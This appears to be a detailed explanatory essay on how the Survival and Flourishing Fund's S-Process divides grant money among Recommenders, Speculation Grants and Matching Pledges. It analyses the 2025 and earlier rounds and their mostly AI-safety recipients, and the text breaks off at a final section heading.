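The Survival and Flourishing Fund says the S-Process is meant to favour projects that at least one Recommender is excited about over projects that everyone likes. Zvi tells applicants that finding a champion is mostly what matters.

Suppose six Recommenders have equal budgets and use the same scale. Each could spend their whole budget on grants they value at 5 or more per dollar. One Recommender values a strange research project at 10 per dollar, and the other five value it at zero. All six value a respectable policy institute at 4 per dollar.

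The research project gets a grant from its one supporter, while the institute gets nothing because every Recommender runs out of money before reaching it. Averaging the scores would favour the institute, which has a combined score of 24 against the project's 10. But the algorithm spends each Recommender's budget without comparing those totals, so the other five Recommenders' indifference doesn't count against the project.

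If budgets were large enough, each Recommender would fund projects worth as little as 4, and the institute might even receive several contributions. A champion therefore helps most when good applicants want far more money than is available. Zvi described the 2026 round this way and would have been happy to see his choices receive vastly more money than the round had.

The published grants fit this explanation. About a third of the organisations on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list received their whole recommendation from a single Track. The fund recommended $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, of which $1,561,000 came from the Freedom Track and $46,000 from the Main Track.

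These figures cannot show which individual recommender strongly supported a grant, because even the smaller Tracks have three members. MIRI's figures are also hard to interpret because its president, Nate Soares, was on the Main Track that year, and a conflict of interest could have reduced that panel's contribution. The Synthetic Mean Recommender gave MIRI nothing, but this may only be because MIRI already had a lot of money from the Freedom Track by the time the software applied the average curve.

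A charity with no passionate supporters can still do well if enough people think it is good, though it is competing for a much smaller pool of money. FAR AI, another safety research group, was recommended $919,000 in 2025, of which $676,000 came through the Synthetic Mean Recommender and only $243,000 through the three Tracks.

The turn-taking calculation allocates money to each Recommender's top priorities as long as that Recommender has some money. Zvi says that everyone's top priorities always get funded, but Tallinn can decide not to defer to a Recommender or can decline the grant afterwards.

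### A harmful project with one supporter

The same property is more worrying if the enthusiast is wrong. Suppose X wants to publish instructions for making a virus more dangerous because its founders believe this would help vaccine developers. A thinks the project is brilliant, and B thinks it could cause a pandemic.

X still gets $383,000. B can refuse to contribute, but was never going to, and the calculation gives B no way to spend money cancelling A's grant. A zero has the same effect whether the person giving it finds the project boring or terrifying.

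Averaging doesn't solve this. With B's opinion entered as zero, the Synthetic Mean Recommender would still give X about $319,000 if it controlled all the money. If B could enter a value of −10 and the software included it in the average, the average curve for X would be −x, and the Synthetic Mean Recommender would give X nothing. But A could still fund X from A's own budget.

Adding Recommenders makes this kind of mistake more likely. If each of twelve people had an independent 5 percent chance of mistaking a harmful project for an excellent one, the chance that at least one of them would do so would be 46 percent. Recommenders talk to one another, which should reduce the risk. B could tell A about a danger that A had overlooked, and A could lower the curve. But if A remained convinced, B would have to persuade Tallinn.

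SFF also lets Recommenders object publicly to a grant, which it marks with an asterisk for each Recommender who wishes to disendorse it. In 2024 the Charter Cities Institute had two asterisks and still received a recommendation of $119,000, all from the Freedom Track. Public objections therefore do not block a recommendation, and these two do not show that the grant was harmful.

The one-enthusiast rule therefore works best for projects, such as unusual mathematics research, whose worst likely result is a wasted grant. A dangerous experiment or a badly judged political campaign can do far more damage than wasting its grant. Other Recommenders may be right to want a veto over such projects, but the S-Process gives one only to the Funder.

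### What a badly drawn curve does

All of these calculations assume that the curves match what people believe. *SFF is very suboptimal* describes a case from 2026 in which they probably didn't. A smart and experienced Recommender entered curves that reached zero by $1.7 million for every applicant. Taken literally, the curves meant that no applicant, whether one researcher or a large institute, could do any more good with money beyond that amount.

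The account's author objected, and the Recommender changed the curves so that money beyond $1.7 million had some value for certain applicants. Another member of the round, who thought they might be that Recommender, replied that the original numbers "made more sense in context" but agreed with the rest of the criticism.

The reply did not explain the context. SFF's lowest estimate for the Main Track was $10 million, or about $1.67 million for each of its six Recommenders. If the person was on that Track, the limit may have come from their expected budget, though this is only a guess. A Recommender expecting that amount could easily assume, mistakenly, that there was no reason to describe what a charity could do with more.

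Such a limit can distort grants even when a Recommender has a small budget. Suppose a large institute could use $5 million and a small group could use $1.7 million. Their first dollars are equally valuable, and both curves are straight lines. A Recommender with $2 million should give the institute about $1.49 million and the group $510,000. But if both curves wrongly reach zero at $1.7 million, they are identical, and each organisation gets $1 million. The institute gets about $490,000 less than it should, even though both amounts are below the limit.

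The problem gets worse if other people have already given the institute $1.7 million. With accurate curves, the Recommender should still give it about $1.06 million, and the small group about $940,000. With the limit in place, further grants to the institute count as worthless, so the group gets $1.7 million and the Recommender has no worthwhile use for the remaining $300,000. The limit applies to everyone's combined grants, so setting it at one person's budget is a mistake even if that person never expects to spend more.

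Few organisations receive enough to reach such a limit. The only recommendation above $1.7 million in 2025 was $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project. The effect on the slope matters more in practice, because it changes how every smaller grant compares with its alternatives.

The $1.7 million limit was also unusually easy to notice because the same number appeared for every applicant. *SFF is very suboptimal* reports more than one case in which a Recommender's curves clearly did not represent their views, and its author thinks most of the problems were subtler. A curve that falls a little too quickly for one charity looks much like a considered judgement. Tallinn would have to compare the curve with the Recommender's notes to find the mistake.

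## Speculation Grants and Matching Pledges

A charity that applied by April 22 could not expect a decision from the S-Process before September, but Speculation Grants get money to some applicants months earlier. A Speculation Grant also gets an application into the round. Matching Pledges hold back part of the recommended funding until the charity has raised money from other donors, and asking for one can increase the sum the software proposes.

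### One person's approval

About 40 Speculators approve the early grants. Each can approve a grant without a vote but is supposed to tell the others. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025), their combined budget had grown from $4 million to about $20 million, or roughly $500,000 each. Tallinn pays for all of it. Each Speculator's budget is just an entry in SFF's spreadsheet, and the money goes straight to the charity. In April and May 2026, Speculators approved more than $8 million.

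Tallinn or an SFF advisor chooses the Speculators. Eighteen have let SFF publish their names, including the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Seth Lazar, and Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka, who designed the programme together. Five of the nine publicly named Recommenders from 2025 are also on the list, so the same person can admit an application and later help judge it.

The Theme Rounds have their own Recommenders but share these Speculators. A charity that restores wetlands reaches the climate experts only after a Speculator has backed it, and most of the Speculators SFF has named are known for their work on AI. SFF asks Speculators to keep the new themes in mind, but a good climate project could still fail to reach those experts because no Speculator recognised its merit.

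SFF has always treated speculation grants as personal judgements. Its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, from the programme's early days, warned that the grants might not fit SFF's long-term vision because individuals had picked them without a committee.

An early grant counts towards the final one. If a charity has already received *Y* and the round recommends a total of *Z*, SFF recommends a further max(0, *Z* − *Y*). A charity that has received $50,000 and has a recommendation of $120,000 gets another $70,000. If the recommendation is only $30,000, the charity keeps its $50,000 and gets nothing more. Accepting an early grant therefore never costs a charity money, though SFF warns that a poor evaluation afterwards can hurt its reputation and the Speculator's.

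The programme has two purposes, speed and admission, but some applicants need only admission. *SFF is very suboptimal* objects that applicants must explain why they need money quickly even if they don't. SFC replied that the question is an optional part of the main form. But a charity with two years of reserves still has to persuade someone to spend part of a limited budget on it.

Many Speculators seem to get around this by making small grants. On the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list, 43 of the 82 Speculation Grants were for $40,000 or less. The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, received an early grant of $10,000 and a total recommendation of $336,000. The early grant can't have made much difference to its finances, but it guaranteed the application a place in the round.

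### How Speculators earn a bigger budget

SFF replenishes a Speculator's budget according to how highly the next round values their grants. It calls the record of each grant an "impact future", by analogy with a financial contract that settles later.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund explains this with an invented Speculator, Alice, who has $200,000 and approves $50,000 for a charity:

1. Alice has $150,000 left.
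2. At the end of the round, SFF runs its software in a special mode to value the grant. The best dollar that Tallinn funds in the round counts as $1 and the others count for less. On this scale the Recommenders' curves might make Alice's $50,000 worth $33,000. If Alice is also a Recommender, SFF removes her own curves first.
3. Tallinn chooses a total sum for replenishing budgets, and SFF divides it in proportion to the value of each grant. If he chooses three times the combined value of all the grants, Alice gets $99,000.
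4. Her budget is now $249,000, which is $49,000 more than she started with.

Alice's gain can come at another Speculator's expense. Suppose the only other early grant was $100,000 from Bob, valued at $17,000 by the Recommenders' curves. The two grants are worth $50,000 together, so Tallinn puts in $150,000, which equals what Alice and Bob gave away. Bob gets back $51,000, losing the $49,000 that Alice gained. If Tallinn put in $300,000, Bob would get $102,000 and roughly break even, while Alice would get $198,000. Tallinn therefore controls the size of the programme, and the Recommenders' valuations determine how much of the money each Speculator gets to spend.

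This system rewards Speculators for predicting what Recommenders will like, regardless of what the charity later achieves. A Speculator who backs an excellent project that the Recommenders undervalue loses budget, just like one who backs a bad project. SFF lets Speculators fund projects the Recommenders are unlikely to value, but anyone who does so often will run out of budget.

The formula also gives full credit for obvious choices. A Speculator who gives $50,000 to a famous laboratory that everybody expects the round to fund earns as much as one who finds an unknown group of equal value and gives it the same amount. Since a charity's first dollars are normally worth the most, ten grants of $10,000 to good charities usually earn more than one grant of $100,000. That may be another reason so many of the 2025 grants were small.

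### The two-week window and whitelisting

Speculators have two weeks after each deadline to approve grants that count for that round. This lets them see who else has applied before they spend their budgets. SFF still says that applying early improves a charity's chances. SFF doesn't promise a response date, but most applicants hear within a few weeks to a month.

If a Speculator approves a grant after the window closes, the charity still receives the money but qualifies for the next round instead of the current one, and the Speculator's budget does not change until then. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) notifies applicants who missed out. A Speculator could still approve their requests, but SFF says they have a better chance of being seen if they reapply after the round ends.

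A Recommender can also add an application by hand, which SFF calls whitelisting. Only applications submitted on time for the current round are eligible. Recommenders may also invite organisations to apply. But a charity without a Speculation Grant depends on a Recommender who already knows its work or chooses to do extra reading.

### What the 95 percent figure means

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that "over 95% of applications evaluated in past rounds received a Speculation Grant". This percentage covers only the applications that reached evaluation, nearly all of which did so by receiving a Speculation Grant, so it does not measure an applicant's chance of getting one.

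Suppose 300 organisations apply. Speculators approve grants for 120 of them, and Recommenders whitelist another five, so the round evaluates 125 applications, 96 percent of which have a Speculation Grant. But an applicant's chance of getting a grant was 120 out of 300, or 40 percent. If 1,000 organisations had applied for the same 120 grants, the share of evaluated applications with a grant would still be 96 percent, but an applicant's chance would be 12 percent. Calculating that chance requires the total number of applications, which SFF did not include in its 2026 call.

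Granted AI, a grant-search website, made this mistake when it wrote that Speculation Grants were "awarded automatically to over 95% of applicants", though only the request is automatic. In another listing, it wrote that "over 95% of applications receive one" and gave June deadlines for the Freedom and Fairness Tracks, which had closed on April 22. A charity that relied on these listings might have planned its year around money it had little chance of getting, or missed the round.

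### A Matching Pledge in dollars

SFF introduced Matching Pledges in 2025. At a rate of 0.5x, Tallinn adds 50 cents to every dollar the charity raises elsewhere. Applicants can choose any rate from 0.25x to 4x, and 22 of the 29 pledges in 2025 were at 1x.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says in *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* that it wants to attract more donors to the causes it supports and make charities less dependent on the S-Process. It also wants to be a predictable partner for other donors and to defer to them, to some extent, on how much a charity should get, so Tallinn pays less if nobody else thinks a project is worth funding.

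SFF's example is an imaginary Beta Institute, which asks for its first $35,000 as an ordinary grant. It chooses a rate of 2x and hopes to raise $50,000 from other donors, so its pledge can't exceed $100,000. The round recommends $100,000 in total. The first $35,000 is an ordinary grant and the other $65,000 is a pledge. Beta has already had a $20,000 Speculation Grant, which SFF subtracts from the ordinary part. What Beta ends up with depends on its fundraising:

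| Raised from other donors | Speculation Grant | Rest of ordinary grant | Matching money | Beta's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20,000 | $15,000 | $0 | $35,000 |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 | $40,000 | $95,000 |
| $32,500 | $20,000 | $15,000 | $65,000 | $132,500 |
| $50,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 | $65,000 | $150,000 |

Beta claims the matching money after each quarter ends by sending SFF copies of its donation receipts. It must be owed at least $10,000 for the quarter, which means raising at least $5,000 at a 2x match or $40,000 at 0.25x. The donations must arrive after SFF announces the pledge and before a deadline that Beta chose in its application, and they can't come from Tallinn or anything he funds.

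### The boost for opting in

To set the boost, the software first calculates all the grants without matching. For each charity, it then estimates how much good the money would do with the outside gifts included, and divides that by the good the grant would do alone. The result is the charity's "leverage multiplier". The software multiplies every Recommender's curve for the charity by this number and calculates all the grants again.

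Suppose a charity takes its whole recommendation as a 1x pledge and claims all of it, and every dollar does the same amount of good. Its multiplier is 2, so a Recommender who valued it at 5 per dollar funds it as if it were worth 10. At 0.25x the multiplier would be 5. Real multipliers should be smaller, because each additional dollar usually does less good and the software accounts for pledges that charities don't fully claim.

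The software counts outside gifts as a benefit of the pledge even if the charity would have received them anyway. Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules, a gift qualifies even if the donor promised it before the pledge existed or has never heard of the pledge. A think tank that raises $400,000 from its regular supporters every autumn could ask for a $100,000 pledge at 0.25x, raise no more than usual, and receive both the pledged money and the largest available boost. It can exclude its regular donors from the match, but SFF doesn't require this.

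### Do matches bring in new money?

Experiments partly support fundraisers' long-held belief that matching offers work. In 2005 the economists Dean Karlan and John List sent letters to more than 50,000 past donors to an American civil liberties group, some with an offer to match their gift and some without. J-PAL's *Effect of Matching Ratios on Charitable Giving in the United States* reports that the offer raised the chance of giving by 22 percent and the revenue per letter by 19 percent. Offering two or three dollars for every dollar worked no better than offering one. Nearly all of the effect came from states that had voted for George W. Bush, so the average may not predict well how other donors would behave.

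*Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Dey and colleagues, 2025) combined 137 estimates from 26 experimental papers. It found that matching greatly increases what charities receive, but much of the increase is the matching donor's own money. If a one-for-one match didn't change what other donors gave, the charity's income would still double.

The more useful number for SFF is the change in what the other donors give. Economists treat a match as a price cut. A one-for-one match halves the price of giving, because a donor spends 50 cents to get a dollar to the charity. Clochard and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of donors' own gifts under matching is about −0.36. Multiplying that by the price change of −0.5 gives an increase of about 18 percent, close to the result of the 2005 experiment. The 18 percent figure may be too high, because studies that find strong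 effects seem more likely to be published. Correcting for this roughly halved the estimated response of donors' own giving across matches and tax-style rebates together.

The table applies the uncorrected elasticity to a $100,000 pledge, assuming that the charity claims all of it and that every dollar does the same amount of good.

| Rate | Outside gifts needed | Gifts the match brought in | Multiplier counting all gifts | Multiplier counting only new gifts |
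|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25x | $400,000 | about $27,000 | 5 | 1.27 |
| 1x | $100,000 | about $15,000 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 4x | $25,000 | about $6,000 | 1.25 | 1.06 |

On these figures, SFF is right that a low matching rate raises more new money per pledged dollar, but it greatly overestimates how much more. A charity that opts in at 0.25x deserves a boost of about a quarter but gets one closer to fivefold.

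Even the quarter may be too high. *Small matches and charitable giving* (Karlan, List and Shafir, 2011) found that matches tended to encourage active supporters to give, while lapsed donors either ignored them or gave less. Some matches below one-for-one reduced giving, for instance when the letter also suggested a gift of $75. Four charities chose a 0.25x match in 2025. They would have to raise $9.1 million to claim their combined $2.3 million, which is more than half of the $15.4 million needed to claim all 29 pledges.

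Most of this research concerns ordinary people giving small sums, but SFF also matches gifts from foundations and rich individuals. A foundation officer who learns that $250,000 will unlock another $250,000 might respond more strongly than a small donor who gets a fundraising letter, or might have set the budget months ago and not respond at all. The experiments don't show which is more common, so the multipliers in the table are only rough guides.

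An ordinary grant might attract donations just as well. Huck's *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match* describes experiments with the Bavarian State Opera in which announcing that a major donor had already given nearly doubled revenue. Matching attracted slightly more donors, but regular donors gave less, and the opera raised less than with the announcement alone. Huck and Rasul likewise concluded that announcing the large gift raised the most. Poorer donors may respond differently. In an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan, matching increased giving by 37 percent.

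The identity of the big donor seems to matter too. In a test by Karlan and List, past donors to an anti-poverty charity gave 81 percent more per letter when the Gates Foundation offered to match their gifts. Karlan and List suggest that a respected funder's support reassures people that a charity is good. Tallinn's support might do the same for an AI safety group. But SFF also publishes its ordinary recommendations, so a charity can advertise one to donors without a match. The software gives ordinary grants no credit for the donations they attract.

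A donor who gives more to a matched charity may also give less to another one, and Clochard and colleagues don't measure that. This is more likely in a small field with overlapping donors. If someone moves $10,000 from one AI safety group to another because the second has a match, the move adds no money to the field, but it still helps the second group claim its pledge. Tallinn would gain more if the money came from a cause he considers less important.

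Matching Pledges probably bring in some new money, though far less than the boost assumes. A better argument for them is deference to other donors, because Tallinn learns even from a gift that would have come anyway that somebody else was willing to pay for the project. That is a reason to offer pledges, but it doesn't justify multiplying a charity's curve by 2 or 5.

### Recommenders and the matching settings

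The boost also depends on settings that Recommenders may not have understood in 2026. *SFF is very suboptimal* calls matching "a fine idea" but its implementation "a mess". Its author says the organisers explained the details only at the very end of the process, and guesses that most Recommenders didn't really know how matching worked. The author thinks several probably left the settings at their defaults, which could be systematically wrong, and adds that applicants can't really predict what will happen if they opt in.

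This is only one Recommender's impression, although the other member of the round who replied agreed with the criticism. SFC's reply corrected several other points in the post but did not address this one. If the complaint is accurate, the software could scale a Recommender's carefully drawn curve for a charity by a number the Recommender had never thought about. With the defaults in place, this error would affect every applicant with a pledge, and discussing the charities in more depth would not fix it.

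### How the 2025 money was divided

Just over half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025 was in ordinary grants that Tallinn had yet to pay, and more than a quarter depended on matching:

| Form of payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ordinary grants, not yet paid | $18.42 million |
| Matching Pledges | $9.71 million |
| Already paid as Speculation Grants | $6.15 million |
| Speculation Grants approved but not yet paid | $0.05 million |
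| Total recommended | $34.33 million |
| Speculation Grants above the final recommendation | $0.59 million |
| Total SFF expected Tallinn to pay | $34.92 million |

The $9.71 million includes $0.88 million that SFF had already awarded as Speculation Grants. MIRI's Speculation Grant of $215,000, for example, was deducted from its recommendation, leaving a pledge of $1,392,000. The 29 published pledges therefore total $8.83 million, which is the most Tallinn could owe on them. He will pay less if charities miss their targets. The last deadlines were on September 30, 2026.

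The $0.59 million comes from early grants that exceeded the round's final recommendations. The Center for AI Safety, for example, received $433,911 from Speculators, but its final recommendation was $289,000. It kept the whole early grant, $144,911 more than recommended, and got nothing further. The Recommenders also recommended $772,000 for its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, so the lower figure doesn't show that they had turned against the group. The Speculators had also decided months earlier, when the charity's needs may have looked different.

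Seven organisations on the 2025 list had overshoots of this kind, and together they account for the full $0.59 million. SFF's figure therefore seems to leave out early grants to applicants who received no recommendation. SFC put the number of proposals in 2025 at about 120, and the published list has 88 entries. If thirty of the other proposals had received $40,000 each, Speculators would have spent another $1.2 million on projects that received no recommendation in the round.

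## What earlier rounds paid, and to whom

SFF finished twelve rounds between the end of 2019 and 2025, totaling about $145 million. Tallinn paid for most of this, but other donors contributed to some rounds.

### Every round since 2019

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has published an estimate and a total for each round:

| Round | Estimate | Total | Compared with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
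| Late 2019 | $1–2 million | $2.01 million | just above |
| First half of 2020 | $0.8–1.5 million | $1.82 million | above |
| Second half of 2020 | $2.5–3 million | $3.63 million | above |
| First half of 2021 | $9–10 million | $9.76 million | within |
| Second half of 2021 | $8–12 million | $9.61 million | within |
| First half of 2022 | $5–10 million | $8.06 million | within |
| Second half of 2022 | $8 million | $10 million | above |
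| First half of 2023 | $10 million | $21 million | above |
| Second half of 2023 | $9–21 million | $21.29 million | just above |
| 2024 main round | $5–15 million | $19.86 million | above |
| 2024 hardware round | $1–4 million | $4.1 million | just above |
| 2025 | $10–20 million | $34.33 million | above |

The 2024 main round figure includes early grants above the final recommendations, while the 2025 figure does not. The 2025 round was the largest of the twelve whether or not those grants are counted, but SFF announced more in total in 2023, when two rounds came to $42 million.

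The total for the second half of 2023 includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with its own evaluators. Tallinn was Lightspeed's largest donor and asked SFF to include it in the total. The S-Process itself recommended $9.16 million (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023), close to the bottom of the range.

The 2024 hardware round was for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", devices that would let outsiders check or restrict how someone uses AI chips. Tallinn supplied about $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and the investor Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. The round is the nearest precedent for the 2026 Theme Rounds, because it also had a single subject and a budget of a few million dollars.

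None of the twelve totals fell below its estimated range, and nine exceeded it. An applicant in 2026 could therefore treat the bottom of the $20 million to $40 million estimate as fairly safe. In early 2025, Tallinn wrote that he had pledged "at least $10M" to that year's round, which matched the bottom of SFF's estimate. The top of that estimate was a guess about what he would decide after reading the evaluations.

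The record is much less useful for predicting how far a round will exceed its estimate, since the excess ranged from $10,000 in 2019 to $14 million in 2025. A larger total also does little to improve an applicant's chances if the number of good applications grows just as fast. The pattern of exceeding estimates holds only for whole rounds, since one panel spent less than its estimate in 2025.

The 2026 Main Round totaled $63.64 million, above its estimate of $14 million to $28 million, but some of the money came from Moskovitz, and nobody could have predicted his contribution from the table.

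### What kinds of work the 2025 round funded

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for 2025 has 88 entries. The table below counts each entry once, with its whole recommendation, under what appears to be its main subject. The last row covers groups that have no clear main subject or whose subject is hard to identify.

| Main work | Entries | Recommended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy, law and strategy | 30 | $13.84 million | 40% |
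| Technical AI safety research and testing | 20 | $5.51 million | 16% |
| Informing the public and officials about AI | 7 | $5.22 million | 15% |
| AI safety training, forums and support | 8 | $3.37 million | 10% |
| Biosecurity | 3 | $2.31 million | 7% |
| Other, mixed or unclear | 20 | $4.08 million | 12% |
| Total | 88 | $34.33 million | 100% |

The first four rows, which cover AI, total 81 percent, though some of the classifications could have gone the other way. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND's technology and security centre count as AI policy here, although both also work on biological risks. Moving them out of AI would lower its share to 77 percent. Medronho, Missing Measures and the Topos Institute are in the last row but may belong with AI research, and moving them there would raise the share to 85 percent.

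*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a slightly higher figure. Its author used the recipients' websites to assign each organisation one or two causes, based on its work in the previous two years. The low estimate for AI counted only money for organisations that clearly worked mainly on AI, and the high estimate added all the money for those that did some AI work. The midpoint was $29.4 million, or 86 percent of the funding. By either method, AI almost certainly received at least three-quarters of the money.

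Policy, law and strategy received two and a half times as much as technical research. The ratio depends partly on counting MIRI as policy, since it used to be known for its mathematics but now works mainly on advocacy. Counting MIRI as technical research would still leave policy ahead, with $12.2 million against $7.1 million.

The recipients outside AI include the forecasting website Metaculus ($750,000), the fertility company Ovelle Bio ($667,000), a longevity project ($220,000) and a charity that plans how to feed people after a global disaster ($30,000). At least two Recommenders publicly objected to the recommendation for Ovelle Bio. The only other 2025 recommendation to draw a public objection was $30,000 for Zig Zag Technology.

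*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* records an impression that SFF used to spread its money more widely, including on reducing the risk of nuclear war, but does not analyse earlier rounds in the same depth. Recipients in the second half of 2023 included the Earth Law Center ($24,000) and the Center for Election Science ($96,000). Mowshowitz writes in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)* that most of the money in the second half of 2021 went to organisations that explicitly identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible.

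### The largest recommendations

The five largest recommendations in 2025 came to $8.1 million, nearly a quarter of the total. The median was about $240,000. All five recipients had received much less from the 2024 main round:

| Recipient | 2024 | 2025 | Largest contribution in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $505,000 | $2,035,000 | Main Track, $1,530,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | $142,000 | $1,635,000 | Main Track, $958,000 |
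| MIRI | $54,000 | $1,607,000 | Freedom Track, $1,561,000 |
| SecureDNA | $128,000 | $1,500,000 | Main Track, $1,423,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $513,500 | $1,311,000 | Main Track, $1,245,000 |

The AI Futures Project forecasts how AI might develop and runs exercises in which people act out a scenario. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that when Kokotajlo left, he risked what looked like most of his net worth to keep the right to criticise the company. The project is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress that it published in April 2025.

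The AI Policy Institute mainly runs opinion polls about AI, but it also lobbies politicians and prepares for AI emergencies. Mowshowitz thought some of its early polls had slanted wording but found the recent ones close to neutral. He accepts the criticism that most people have only weak opinions about AI, but thinks somebody still needs to measure those opinions.

MIRI has concluded that alignment research is very unlikely to succeed in time. It now campaigns for an international agreement to halt AI progress, and it has closed the team that studied the theoretical foundations of AI agents.

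SecureDNA works on biosecurity. Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and SecureDNA's software checks these orders for sequences from dangerous organisms so that suppliers do not unknowingly help someone build a pathogen.

Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, the Alignment Forum (a related website for technical research) and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. Its running costs are around $3 million a year, partly covered by income from the venue. Lightcone was Mowshowitz's first choice for donations of any kind, though he notes that he is on the board of its former parent organisation.

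Some other groups received smaller recommendations in the 2025 round, even though it was much larger than the previous one. The recommendation for the Center for AI Safety fell from $1,146,000 to $289,000, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's fell from $1,083,000 to $565,000. A charity that hired staff expecting SFF to repeat its last grant could easily have been short of money a year later.

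### Why the Freedom Track spent so much

The panels came fairly close to their estimates in 2024, but not in 2025. All figures are in millions of dollars:

| Panel | 2024 estimate | 2024 total | 2025 estimate | 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 3–10 | 11.78 | 6–12 | 14.97 |
| Freedom Track | 1–3 | 3.29 | 2–4 | 13.99 |
| Fairness Track | 1–3 | 2.26 | 2–4 | 1.80 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none | 1.69 | none | 3.58 |

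The round exceeded the top of its estimate by $14.3 million, and the Freedom Track exceeded the top of its own by $10 million. All three panels could fund any application in the round, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund says the Recommenders "crossed track boundaries substantially", which made the division into Tracks less meaningful. The Freedom Track's excess therefore doesn't show that Tallinn had decided to spend far more on freedom.

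The Freedom Track's five largest contributions went to MIRI, the research organisation PIBBSS ($1,002,000), RAND's centre ($749,000), the Alignment of Complex Systems research group ($689,000) and the AI Policy Institute ($584,000). None of them works mainly on free speech, privacy or self-government. Mowshowitz, one of the panel's three members, says he focused on groups trying to "ensure AI does not kill everyone". He favoured unconventional technical research and work that influences the policies of governments and AI laboratories. The panel's grants mostly fit that description, although SFF does not publish what each member recommended.

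The Freedom Track's total therefore mainly reflects how much Tallinn was willing to defer to three people. He has not explained why he deferred to them so much more than to the Fairness panel. They may have shared his priorities more closely or put in more work. Recommenders who spend more time tend to get larger budgets, and Mowshowitz says he worked well beyond the required hours. Both publicly named members of the Freedom panel had also served on it in 2024, so Tallinn already knew their judgement. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because Irene Solaiman had also returned to the Fairness panel.

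SFF also divided the 2025 money by the Tracks that applicants had flagged on their forms:

| Flag on the application | Recommended |
|---|---|
| Neither | $18.91 million |
| Both freedom and fairness | $10.71 million |
| Fairness only | $3.60 million |
| Freedom only | $1.11 million |

The Freedom panel's $13.99 million is the money that a group of evaluators directed, while the freedom-only figure of $1.11 million is the money that went to applicants who chose freedom and left fairness blank. Applicants could freely flag both Tracks, and a project against concentrated power can usually claim to serve both values. SFF has not published how many applicants flagged only freedom, so the $1.11 million does not show that they did badly.

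Applications that flagged freedom, with or without fairness, received $11.82 million from all sources. Even if all of that had come from the Freedom panel, the panel would still have directed $2.17 million to applicants who had not asked for its attention. The actual figure must be higher, because other panels supported some of the same applications.

Applicants who flagged only fairness received $3.6 million, twice what the Fairness panel directed to all applicants, so at least half of their money came from elsewhere. A Track's estimated budget is therefore a poor guide to how much money is available for its cause.

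### What is known about results

The Survival and Flourishing Fund generally does not follow up on its grants, so it has no systematic evaluation of their results. It may, though, share an application with other donors who want to evaluate the applicant's work retroactively, and it asks outside donors to report any impact from its published suggestions.

Recommenders consider what an applicant has already achieved, so a new grant can be an informal judgment of earlier work. Mowshowitz thinks donors should also reward exceptional past work for its own sake, and he names the AI Futures Project as a strong case. About 35 of the 80 organisations on SFF's 2024 list appeared again in 2025. But the others may not have reapplied, and evaluators judged the returning organisations on their future plans as well as their past results.

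The most detailed public evidence on what recipients achieved comes from Mowshowitz's guide for donors:

- The Vice President of the United States read *AI 2027* and took it seriously.
- The Center for AI Safety helped a Californian AI safety bill, SB 1047, get as far as it did. (The governor eventually vetoed it.)
- The Future Society helped persuade the European Union to cover the most advanced general-purpose models in its AI Act, according to sources Mowshowitz finds credible. It also helped improve the code of practice that followed.
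- The AI Standards Lab got some of its work into official standards.
- The Effective Institutions Project helped improve safety practices at a major AI laboratory. Mowshowitz says he confirmed this from private information, so nobody else can check it.

SFF's money plausibly contributed to some of these. A commenter on Tallinn's overview of his 2024 giving credited him with much of the help that got *AI 2027* started. The $505,000 that SFF recommended in 2024 could have helped pay for the scenario, but the $2,035,000 came too late.

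This is useful evidence that the grants did more than pay salaries. But it comes from Mowshowitz, who helped choose several of the recipients and warns that he had no time to investigate most of them seriously. His guide also leaves out organisations he considers poor choices for further donations, so readers cannot tell from it how often grants fail. Even the successes are mostly gains in attention and influence. A politician who reads a scenario may not act differently, and nobody has measured whether any of this work made an AI catastrophe less likely.

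The guide also shows how quickly a recipient's situation can change. SFF recommended $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which monitors the safety records of AI companies. By the time Mowshowitz published the guide later that year, AI Lab Watch's founder was unsure whether to continue the project and was no longer accepting donations. SFF also recommended $311,000 for SaferAI, whose leader left after the round to start a company. A funder that followed its recipients could learn from both changes, though neither means that the grant was a mistake.

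Even a small programme can follow up on its grants. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* reports what became of grants from a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, who was also an SFF Recommender in 2024. One grant supported a campaign to change how Seattle votes. Its proposal lost, but a rival reform that opponents had put forward as a distraction unexpectedly passed. The update leaves open whether this counts as a success. Most of SFF's grants would be at least as hard to judge, since they fund an organisation's general work rather than a single project. A short account of what happened to each one would still give the next Recommenders better information than the applicants' own descriptions.

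### Where another $15 million would have gone

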